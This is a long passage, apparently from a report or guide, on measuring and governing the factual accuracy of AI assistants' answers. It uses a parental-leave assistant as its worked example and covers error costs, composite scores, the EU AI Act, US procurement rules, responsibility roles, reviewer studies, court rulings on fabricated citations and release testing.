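Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions a month, and in one month out of 50 an outdated page makes every answer wrong. The average error rate is still 2 percent, but the loss in the bad month is €500,000. If errors were independent, a month's losses would seldom exceed €15,000. A single check at the start of each month is worth far more than €8, because the firm can correct the page before it affects other answers. If the check has an 80 percent chance of catching the error, its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.8 × €500,000 = €8,000, but the benefit falls to zero if the checker relies on the same outdated page.

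Extreme losses are harder to account for because a firm may set its policy before it has seen one. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 wrong answers cost €50 each and the remaining one costs €450,000. The average loss is still about €500, so the firm should check every answer. But with a 2 percent error rate, the €450,000 error occurs only about once in 50,000 answers. A firm that reviewed 1,000 answers would almost certainly miss it, estimate the average loss at €50 and the benefit of a check at €0.80, and stop checking. A small firm that could not survive a loss of €450,000 would also have reason to pay more for checks than their expected benefit.

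Some losses cannot be given a price. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. A developer can penalise missed cancers more heavily than false alarms, but choosing how much more heavily assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. For such uses, an organisation can require a person to check every answer regardless of the formula's result, or not use the model.

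### Composite scores and minimum thresholds

An organisation that scores several dimensions has to decide how to combine the scores. The usual composite is the weighted average Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where sᵢ is the score on dimension i and wᵢ is its weight. A firm comparing two assistants might, for example, give accuracy double weight.

| Dimension | Weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
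| Accuracy | 2 | 70 | 90 |
| Groundedness | 1 | 96 | 89 |
| Completeness | 1 | 95 | 84 |
| Consistency | 1 | 98 | 88 |
| Timeliness | 1 | 97 | 86 |
| Validity | 1 | 100 | 93 |
| Composite score | | 89.4 | 88.6 |

Assistant A has the higher composite score even though accuracy counts double and 30 percent of A's claims are false, compared with 10 percent of B's. An assistant with perfect marks on the other five scores could reach a composite score of 85 with an accuracy of only 47.5.

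Setting a minimum threshold for each dimension prevents a high score for validity from making up for false claims. The task should determine the threshold for accuracy. If each answer makes one claim, a mistake costs €500 and nobody checks the answers, the break-even error rate of 1 percent implies a minimum accuracy of 99 percent. Both assistants fall below this minimum, which their composite scores do not show.

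Thresholds still involve judgement. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that when an IT department sets the weights of a composite score, the score reflects the department's priorities rather than those of the people who use the data. The same could happen with thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that developers who report metrics separately still have to decide which matter most, but they do so when they set the thresholds, where outsiders can see the choice more easily. Using several thresholds also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. If each of six independent tests wrongly fails it 5 percent of the time, it will fail at least one 26 percent of the time.

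### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a version of fitness for use a legal requirement. *Article 15*, which the European Commission has published online, requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

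High-risk systems include those for listed uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, and some regulated products such as medical devices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Act imposes a direct legal duty of accuracy only on high-risk systems. The duty would therefore probably apply to a system that helps decide who receives a public benefit, but probably not to an assistant that only explains the parental leave policy.

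The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk requirements. According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act sets no numerical level of accuracy. *Recital 74*, in the Act's explanatory preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends for it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the Commission's request for technical standards defined accuracy as the capability to perform the task the system was designed for, and distinguished this from statistical accuracy. The Act thus deals with unplanned uses by making the provider name a purpose, which is easier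 for a melanoma detector than for a general question-answering model.

Providers must list their metrics in the technical documentation, justify them, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. The group figures matter because overall accuracy can be high even when a system fails completely on a small group. Melanoma is so rare that a program that never detects it could be right about 99.8 percent of the time. Similarly, if 98 percent of a firm's staff have served a year and get 16 weeks of leave, while newer staff get 12, an assistant that always answers "16 weeks" is right for 98 percent of staff and wrong for all the newer ones.

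Testing groups separately requires many checks. A public service that answers in five languages on six subjects has 30 combinations of language and subject, so checking 300 answers for each means checking 9,000 in total. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that developers often balance their test data on one characteristic at a time, which can leave combinations of characteristics poorly represented.

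In most cases, providers assess their own compliance. A checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, treats whether accuracy thresholds suit the intended use as a question that needs a contextual assessment rather than a yes or no. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Once the EU has adopted such a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect prEN 18229-2 to cover how to choose, measure and document metrics but to leave acceptable levels to providers. Outsiders have trouble following the development of these standards. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

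Critics disagree about whether the Act demands too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment delayed those demands without fixing them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that providers will meet such an open-ended requirement with superficial evaluations. Both could be right, since a provider may spend a lot on documentation and still choose a metric that hides the errors that matter. The delay will help only if someone uses it to work out acceptable error rates for particular uses.

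### "Truth-seeking" in US federal procurement

The US government regulates the factual quality of language models through its purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas.

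*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets out how agencies should carry out the order. Agencies had to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. It does not cover national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

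The memorandum distinguishes the evidence that agencies must always request from further evidence that they may request when the planned use calls for it.

| Always | Where the use calls for it |
|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | What the developer did in training that affects factuality and grounding |
| A model, system or data card, often with benchmark scores | Instructions to the model on handling incomplete or contradictory information |
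| Guides for users | Scores for bias, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Features that cite sources, and changes made by resellers |

An agency can learn little from the minimum evidence about how often a model will be wrong in the agency's own work. Benchmark scores are based on other people's questions, and a reporting channel, which can be a general inbox, collects only the errors that users notice. Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the memorandum doesn't specify what error rate counts as a violation.

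The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, comes closer to fitness for use. It asks them to state each system's intended use and "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds", but it suggests no figures. In the attached contract clause, the contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual and grounded outputs. A contractor could keep this promise even if its model made many mistakes. But if the government reports repeated or systemic inaccuracies, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense. If the contractor fails to remedy a material breach, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or end the contract.

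The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, revised how firm the duty should be. Its March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, and its June draft dropped that qualifier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The final clause removes most mentions of the principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may run automated tests of truthfulness and suspend use at any time.

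Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that makes outputs less truthful. They can only report what they measure, and detecting a small rise in the error rate requires checking thousands of answers. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), so the wording may change again.

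The Pentagon issued its own guidance the following day. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory, but that buyers can adapt the template language to the context and risk of each purchase.

Much of the criticism concerns who decides what counts as truthful or neutral. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman, who called the requirement for unbiased AI principles technically and contractually "unworkable". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final clause an improvement, but thought an administration could still interpret its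 wording on accuracy broadly to pursue a political agenda.

An agreed reference and a maximum error rate would reduce that risk for ordinary factual tasks. A vendor could then show that its model answers questions about tax deadlines correctly, and an official who disliked the vendor would have less room to argue otherwise. This would not settle disputes where the parties cannot agree on an authoritative source.

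### Writing an error rate into a contract

Neither Article 15 nor these US documents set an error rate, so a buyer who wants one has to specify it. Besides a limit such as "at most 1 percent errors", the parties must agree on which questions count, whether to count each false claim or each answer containing one, which version of which document serves as the reference, and who draws and checks the sample.

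The buyer and supplier also have to agree on how much proof the buyer can demand. Suppose a contract allows an error rate of 1 percent, and the buyer wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting an assistant that errs that often. With a sample of 300 answers, the assistant passes only if every answer is right. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would pass 22 percent of the time. With 3,000 answers, the buyer can allow up to 20 errors, and the same assistant would pass about 92 percent of the time. At €4 a check, the larger test costs €12,000, and the buyer may have to repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

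## Who is responsible for a generated answer

A contract can make a supplier responsible for an error rate. But when an assistant tells an employee that she gets 12 weeks of leave instead of 16, someone has to find out why, correct the answer and compensate for any loss. An organisation decides in advance who does this for stored data. Responsibility for a generated answer is harder to assign because several parties each control part of the process, and none of them sees the answer before the employee does.

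### Owners, stewards and custodians

Data governance traditionally makes the owner accountable for a set of data, the steward responsible for its daily quality and the custodian responsible for the systems that hold it. Under the British government's *Data ownership model* (2026), the owner is a senior person who approves changes to the data but doesn't need to know them in detail. *Data Governance Roles*, a guide from Virginia's state data office (ODGA), adds that an owner needs the authority and budget to make decisions, and that a custodian may be an outside supplier.

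These roles require something to own. Under the British guidance, an information asset is a body of information "defined and managed as a single ...", and organisations should name an owner for every critical data asset. A staff handbook fits this definition, but the generated sentence "You get 12 weeks" does not, because it isn't in any register and nobody approved it.

The guidance acknowledges that its ownership model is already hard to apply to merged data, and two of its solutions are useful for generated answers. First, a data platform or service usually needs a product or service owner, who is accountable for how it operates and how people use it. Second, an organisation that receives data from a third party owns its copy, while the sender still owns the original.

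### Five parties to one answer

At least five parties can influence what the leave assistant tells an employee.

| Party | What it controls | How it could contribute to "12 weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and new versions | The model overlooks the condition about a year's service |
| Deploying firm | The choice of model, the search step and the index | The index still contains the old handbook |
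| Document owner | The text of the handbook | The handbook contains a typing error |
| Prompt author | The system prompt | The prompt tells the model always to give a definite figure |
| User | The question, and what she does with the answer | She doesn't mention that she has worked there for six years |

The classical roles fit the document owner well and the others less well. The model provider resembles an outside custodian, but a custodian carries out the owner's requirements. A firm that rents a model has little say in how the provider trains it. The prompt author influences every answer but may be just the developer who set up the assistant. The classical roles include the user only as someone whose needs the data should meet.

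The five possible causes of the wrong leave figure can now be assigned.

| Cause | Who can prevent a repeat | Who is accountable under the classical division |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook is wrong | The steward corrects it | The personnel director, who owns the handbook |
| The search step finds an old copy | The steward marks it as expired, and the custodian removes it from the index | The personnel director |
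| The search step misses the right page | The team that runs the search step | Nobody, since every document is correct |
| The model misreads the right page | The provider improves the model, or the firm replaces it | Nobody |
| No document exists | The directors write the policy down, and the prompt author tells the model to abstain | Nobody, until there is a document to own |

(The second cause is hard to assign if the system has lost the link between an embedding and its document.)

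The most difficult case is when the model misreads a page. Only the firm knows its leave policy, but usually only the provider can change the model, so each can blame the other. Making the firm's service owner accountable for all the assistant's answers, whatever caused the error, would settle who is responsible. The rule about copies supports this approach. Once the assistant has given an employee an answer, the firm treats that answer as its own and raises any fault in the model with the provider separately.

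A service owner cannot approve every answer in advance, but can be accountable for the error rate and the log, and for sending each complaint to the party who can act on it. The role therefore needs authority over the search step, the system prompt and the choice of model, so a steward with authority only over documents could not fill it.

More than five parties are involved, because providers also rely on outside companies to improve their models' answers. For *Think About an LLM Like a Toddler*, Stelmaszak, Xue and colleagues (2025) interviewed 70 people who train language models at nine such companies and analysed 372 pages of documents. They argue that the quality of generated text is difficult to describe in terms of accuracy, completeness and consistency, which were traditionally applied to stored information and to computations that always give the same result. They also argue that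 people and tools produce quality together, and that the dimensions that matter emerge during the work. For example, if trainers prefer direct answers to hedged ones, the model might be more likely to guess when an employee asks it about leave years later.

This is a short conference paper. Interviews with trainers can show how they understand quality, but not whether their work makes answers more accurate. Shared production of an answer also does not stop anyone from comparing it with the firm's policy.

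### The reviewer who approves each answer

A common solution is to have a person approve each answer before anyone uses it. This makes the answer more like a record, since a named person has seen and accepted it. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on doctors who edit AI-drafted notes, points out that this works only if the reviewer is good at reviewing and the review actually happens. It finds that published evidence on such notes doesn't establish either condition.

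Experiments give some idea of how well people catch errors in a model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

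That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the doctors consulted the model, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

An older experiment shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

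| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Checking a leave policy should be easier than reading a mammogram, because the reviewer can open the handbook. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is a reason to show reviewers the source passage beside each answer. But errors were far more frequent in these experiments than they are in most company assistants. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, a reviewer reads about 49 correct answers for every wrong one and has little reason to stay alert.

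Reviewers also have to decide which answers to check closely, and they may have no way to tell. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a model's answers without an indication of uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When the system displayed its uncertainty about the answer as a whole, participants reported searching the web for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. This was an improvement, but it still left nearly half of the wrong answers unsearched.

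A better display can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of presenting the steps an AI agent had taken. Participants found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions when the design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Human review can work well for some kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human reviewers reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. This may be partly because a misheard word, unlike a wrong number of weeks, often looks out of place in its sentence.

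Approval also changes how carefully users check answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and employees notice five of them, so 15 do harm. The firm then adds a reviewer, and employees stop checking the answers she approves. If she catches 60 percent of the errors, eight do harm. If she catches 20 percent, as the inexperienced radiologists did, 16 do harm, one more than without the review. Under these assumptions, review reduces harm only if the reviewer catches more than the 25 percent of errors that employees would have noticed themselves.

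### Automated help for reviewers

A firm could give the reviewer a program that checks the answer for errors first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using several catches more errors than using the best one alone, though Litvak did not count false alarms. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.

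Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in judge models that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. They gave the models pairs of notes identical except for one error and measured how well the judges' scores separated the flawed note from the sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across eight judge designs, this measure ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was something left out.

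Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem, but the model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent of sound notes. A human reviewer could use a similar list, such as the five things that every answer about parental leave should cover.

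Instructions to an automated reviewer can also make it check less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that could look up facts while checking drafts, 30 percent of which contained errors. The model made about seven fewer lookups when the prompt put the error rate at 3 percent than when it gave the true rate. The study tested only one model and no people, but it suggests that whoever writes the prompt shares responsibility for errors the reviewer misses.

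### What courts and clients have decided

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer held the deploying organisation responsible. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and it held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*).

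The conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably not a modern language model. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the error arose. Under that reasoning, a customer does not have to check one part of a company's website against another, and the company has to ensure that the parts agree. The decision does not bind other courts, and it left open what checks would have been enough.

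A warning that the assistant may be wrong is a weak substitute for checking its answers. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure seems to offer organisations limited legal protection. In one experiment they review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information looks more promising, since describing where a system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task.

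The person who signs a court filing is responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT invented. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a later case in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed that decisions cited in a filing did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later vacated. If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors independently, both miss only 16 percent. The second review helps much less if the judge assumes that the lawyer has already checked the cases.

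Sanctions have not stopped fabricated citations from appearing in court filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings that contain them, and the number is growing every year. Sanctions may still have some effect, because more people now use AI to write filings and the share with invented cases could be falling.

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report had cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither party's review caught the false references before publication, and an academic at the University of Sydney noticed them afterwards. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The refund implied that checking was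 part of what the client had paid for, but it was a settlement between two parties and set no rule for others.

In 2026, New York's courts put the duty to check AI-generated material into a written rule. The rule took effect on 1 June and includes model text that individual judges may adopt (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*). Where a judge adopts it, anyone who uses AI for a filing must "carefully review" the filing and "independently ensure" that it contains no fictitious cases or other fictitious material. Their signature on the filing certifies that they have done so. The same requirements apply to people who represent themselves without a lawyer.

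Williams, who works for the New York courts, objects that the rule gives the job of evaluating AI to the people least able to do it. A careful reviewer needs to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a person is to notice them, and Williams finds no adequate evidence on these points for legal work. The rule is also harder to follow for omissions. A lawyer can look up a cited case, but can find an important case that the model left out only by repeating the research that the tool was supposed to do.

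Even looking up citations is hard to automate. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4 percent of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0 percent. These figures imply that about 41 percent of its flags were correct, so more than half of the citations a lawyer followed up on would have nothing wrong with them. Restricted access to legal databases also limited the agents, as it does litigants who cannot afford a subscription.

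Most of these decisions hold that whoever issues an answer or signs a document is responsible for it to the people who rely on it. This principle determines who compensates the employee who got the wrong leave figure, but the firm still has to decide whether the search team, the prompt author or the provider should prevent the next error.

### Published role designs

Williams also describes the AI policy that New York's court system has published for its own staff. A technology division decides which AI tools judges and court employees may use. Its approval means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. Under the policy, general-purpose models are unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations. Judges may delegate drafting but not judgment, and the courts' advisory committee recommends that they independently validate a tool's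 output before relying on it. Someone is therefore responsible for each answer, but nobody has to measure how often the approved tools are wrong.

*Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization* (Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues), published by the accounting and consulting firm EY, divides responsibility in more detail. It includes a template that assigns five groups of controls to named roles. A "responsible" role does the work, and an "accountable" role answers for the result.

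| Control | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and access | Technology owner | Business owner | Risk department | Data steward |
| Policies | Business owner | Risk department | Technology owner | Internal audit |
| Guardrails (automatic checks and limits) | Technology owner | Business owner | Risk department | Data steward |
| Provenance and audit | Technology owner | Risk department | Data steward | Internal audit |
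| Evaluation | Technology owner | Business owner | Risk department | Stakeholders |

The template handles the misread page better than the classical division does, because it makes the business owner accountable for evaluation whatever caused the error. But it gives the data steward little to do. The steward is consulted about provenance and only informed about data and access, although stewards know how to find faults like a wrong handbook. A firm that adopted the template would still need someone to look after the documents.

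The template also has no row for the human reviewer, even though Shoeibi and colleagues want people to review high-stakes answers. They acknowledge that such review does not scale to a whole enterprise. Their suggested limits on unsupported claims, which they label hypothetical, are fewer than one per 1,000 outputs in audit work, five in tax and ten in consulting.

The EY paper recommends linking every claim to an authoritative source, but errors in its own references show how much depends on someone doing the checks. Its reference list gives the EU's AI Act the number 2024/1234 instead of 2024/1689, and it cites a mathematics paper on Hardy–Sobolev spaces to support a statement about knowledge graphs. It is unclear whether a person or a model made these mistakes, but the paper was published with them under the names of four specialists in AI quality and deployment.

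None of these publications reports whether its division of roles reduced wrong answers. The British guidance suggests judging success by better data quality scores, fewer problems and more satisfied users, but gives no results. A firm could collect some evidence itself by secretly adding known errors to the answers its reviewers see. If a reviewer caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the firm could estimate her catch rate at 60 percent, with a plausible range of about 46 to 72 percent. Someone other than the reviewer would have to run the test, and the service owner would have to decide what to do if the rate was too low.

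## Testing, release and monitoring as a quality cycle

Planting errors among the answers a reviewer checks measures her catch rate for one period and one version of the assistant. The assistant and the questions keep changing, so the firm has to repeat its measurements and decide in advance what it will do with the results. Organisations that manage stored data can follow the cycle for this in ISO 8000-61 (ISO, 2016), which specifies the processes of data quality management.

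### The ISO 8000-61 cycle

Like the cycle of Wang and colleagues, the standard is based on plan-do-check-act. Its steps are planning, control, assurance and improvement. During control, people process the data according to written instructions while specialists monitor the results. Assurance and improvement begin when the same kind of fault keeps coming back.

The table applies the four steps to the assistant that answers questions about parental leave.

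| Step | What happens to data | What the firm does for the leave assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Collect users' needs and turn them into requirements | Sets a maximum error rate, agrees to treat the handbook as correct, and writes test questions |
| Control | Issue instructions, process the data, monitor the results | Releases a version that passes the test, logs its answers and checks a sample every week |
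| Assure | Review recurring faults and measure data and process | Notices that many wrong answers concern new staff, and measures the error rate for that group |
| Improve | Find the root cause, correct the data, change the process | Finds that "16 weeks" and "after a year's service" are in different chunks, and changes how the software cuts up the handbook |

The firm then returns to planning and adds questions from new staff to its test.

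Control and improvement work less well for answers than for records. During control, the people who process data can follow their instructions exactly, whereas the assistant's system prompt makes some answers more probable without guaranteeing any of them. During improvement, a database designer can often remove a cause of errors permanently, for instance with a form that rejects impossible dates. A better prompt might reduce misreadings of the handbook from 4 to 2 percent of answers, but any answer could still contain one, so the firm has to keep measuring after changing the prompt.

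ISO 8000-61 covers data sets, including electronic documents, but excludes detailed methods, so it does not help a firm decide how many of a language model's answers to check. The 2016 edition is still current, though ISO is reviewing it. In March 2026, ISO opened a ballot on ISO 8000-3, a proposed management system standard that is also about managing data. In July, RIMPA's *ISO 8000-3* (2026), a notice from a records management association, listed the standard as under development.

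### The Japanese guidebook

The closest official attempt to extend this cycle to a model's answers is Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026). Japan AISI is the country's AI Safety Institute, a government initiative. Its guidebook follows the structure of ISO 8000-61 for governance and divides the life of data into eight stages. One of them, "Evaluation of Output", has six steps:

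1. Prepare the evaluation data.
2. Compare the outputs with reliable data.
3. Remove inappropriate responses.
4. Write error reports.
5. Send feedback to the data holders.
6. Send feedback to the system owners.

Answers are checked against an "authoritative source of truth", the agreed place where an organisation keeps accurate and current information. For the leave assistant, this is the handbook. A report that the assistant used an outdated copy would go to the personnel director, and a report that it misread the current version would go to the service owner. The guidebook starts from the premise "Garbage in, Garbage out" and describes hallucination as a risk when data are limited or unclear. Its evaluation stage can also reveal errors that poor data did not cause, because it compares answers with the handbook.

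Japan AISI tells organisations to define targets and tolerance levels that suit the system's purpose, but its guide gives no numbers for the evaluation stage. Japan AISI cannot know how much a wrong answer costs a particular firm, but it could have shown how to derive a limit from that cost.

A bigger gap is that the evaluation stage has no rule for drawing a sample of answers or choosing its size. The guidebook presents the stage as the final check before answers reach users, which implies checking all of them. But evaluation data contain only questions that someone has thought of in advance. When an employee asks a new question, software has no prepared answer to compare with the assistant's. It would have to find and interpret the right passage in the handbook, a task the assistant may have just failed. Most firms will instead test the assistant before release and check a sample of its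 answers afterwards.

The guidebook also leaves open what to do when no authoritative source exists. If two regional handbooks disagree, the personnel director can decide which one applies. If nobody has written the rule down, the assistant should abstain, and a test can check whether it does. But an employee may ask whether to take her leave before or after a reorganisation, and no document determines the right answer. The firm can check the factual claims in the reply, but it has no reference for judging the advice.

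Later versions may fill some of these gaps. In December 2025, Japan AISI merged the guidebook's section on implementation into another part because it contained so little, and said it would expand the material. The May 2026 version mainly turned a set of slides into continuous text.

### Generative AI in NIST, ISO and bank guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024. NIST uses the term "confabulation" for false content stated confidently. It suggests that organisations review the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release and during use, and avoid judging a system by narrow or anecdotal tests. The profile is voluntary and sets no error rate.

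ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify a firm against it. The firm must decide what to monitor, how and when, and must evaluate the results. It could meet these requirements with a limit of either 10 percent or 1 percent wrong answers, so a certificate is evidence that the firm follows a procedure but not that its model's answers are accurate.

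American bank supervisors have more experience with checking what models produce. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes how a bank should validate a model before first use, monitor it afterwards and compare its outputs with what happened (outcomes analysis). If the results keep falling outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to purchased models, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

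This would suit a firm that rents a language model, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations about risk management still apply to such systems, and that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them. Outcomes analysis would also need more work for answers than for forecasts. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default eventually learns which ones did, but a firm learns whether an answer about leave was right only if somebody checks it or an employee complains.

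In November, one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), addressed generative models in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The term "super intelligence" comes from a recent executive order and covers what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

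The framework suggests that monitoring thresholds may depend on the consequences of an error, and that banks may watch for rare harmful events as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Watching for rare events addresses extreme losses that an average hides. But the framework creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

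### Test questions and the release decision

None of these documents supplies the numbers, so the firm has to choose its own. It can start with a fixed set of test questions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests at least 100 examples for a new application and more for a risky one. For RAG systems, it recommends scoring the search step separately from the answer and including questions that the system's documents cannot answer. A set of 200 questions for the leave assistant might look like this.

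| Type of question | Number | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | "I've been here six years. How much leave do I get?" | 16 weeks |
| Missing information | 40 | "How much leave do I get?" | 16 weeks after a year's service, 12 before that |
| Earlier policy | 40 | "What was the rule last December?" | 12 weeks |
| No answer in the documents | 40 | "Can I split my leave between two calendar years?" | The handbook does not cover this |

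The questions in the set are, on average, much harder than those employees normally ask, so the error rate on the set does not estimate the error rate in use. To estimate that rate, the firm needs a random sample of real questions, and checking it against a limit as low as 1 percent requires hundreds of them. The 200 questions in the set are better for comparing a new version with the old one.

Comparing the two versions question by question is most informative. Suppose the old version gets 8 questions wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong, having corrected 3 of the old errors and introduced 7 others. If the two versions were equally good, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and the chance of 7 or more new errors would be 176/1,024, or about 17 percent. That is weak evidence that the new version is worse. With 9 new errors and 1 correction, the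 chance of a result at least that unfavorable to the new version would be about 1 percent.

The firm should also read the new errors. Seven mistakes about staff in their first year would be a good reason to delay the release, whatever the calculation shows. Running the old version twice also helps, because sampling alone can turn some right answers into wrong ones. If six answers change between those two runs, ten changes after an edit are weaker evidence that the edit caused them.

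A test set becomes less reliable the more often developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they try ten prompts that each have a true error rate of 4 percent on such questions. If the prompts' mistakes were independent, the best of the ten would by luck get only about 4 of the 200 questions wrong, or 2 percent. Overlapping mistakes will make this effect smaller, but the firm should still keep some questions that the developers never see and use them only for the release decision.

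### Prompt changes that make answers worse

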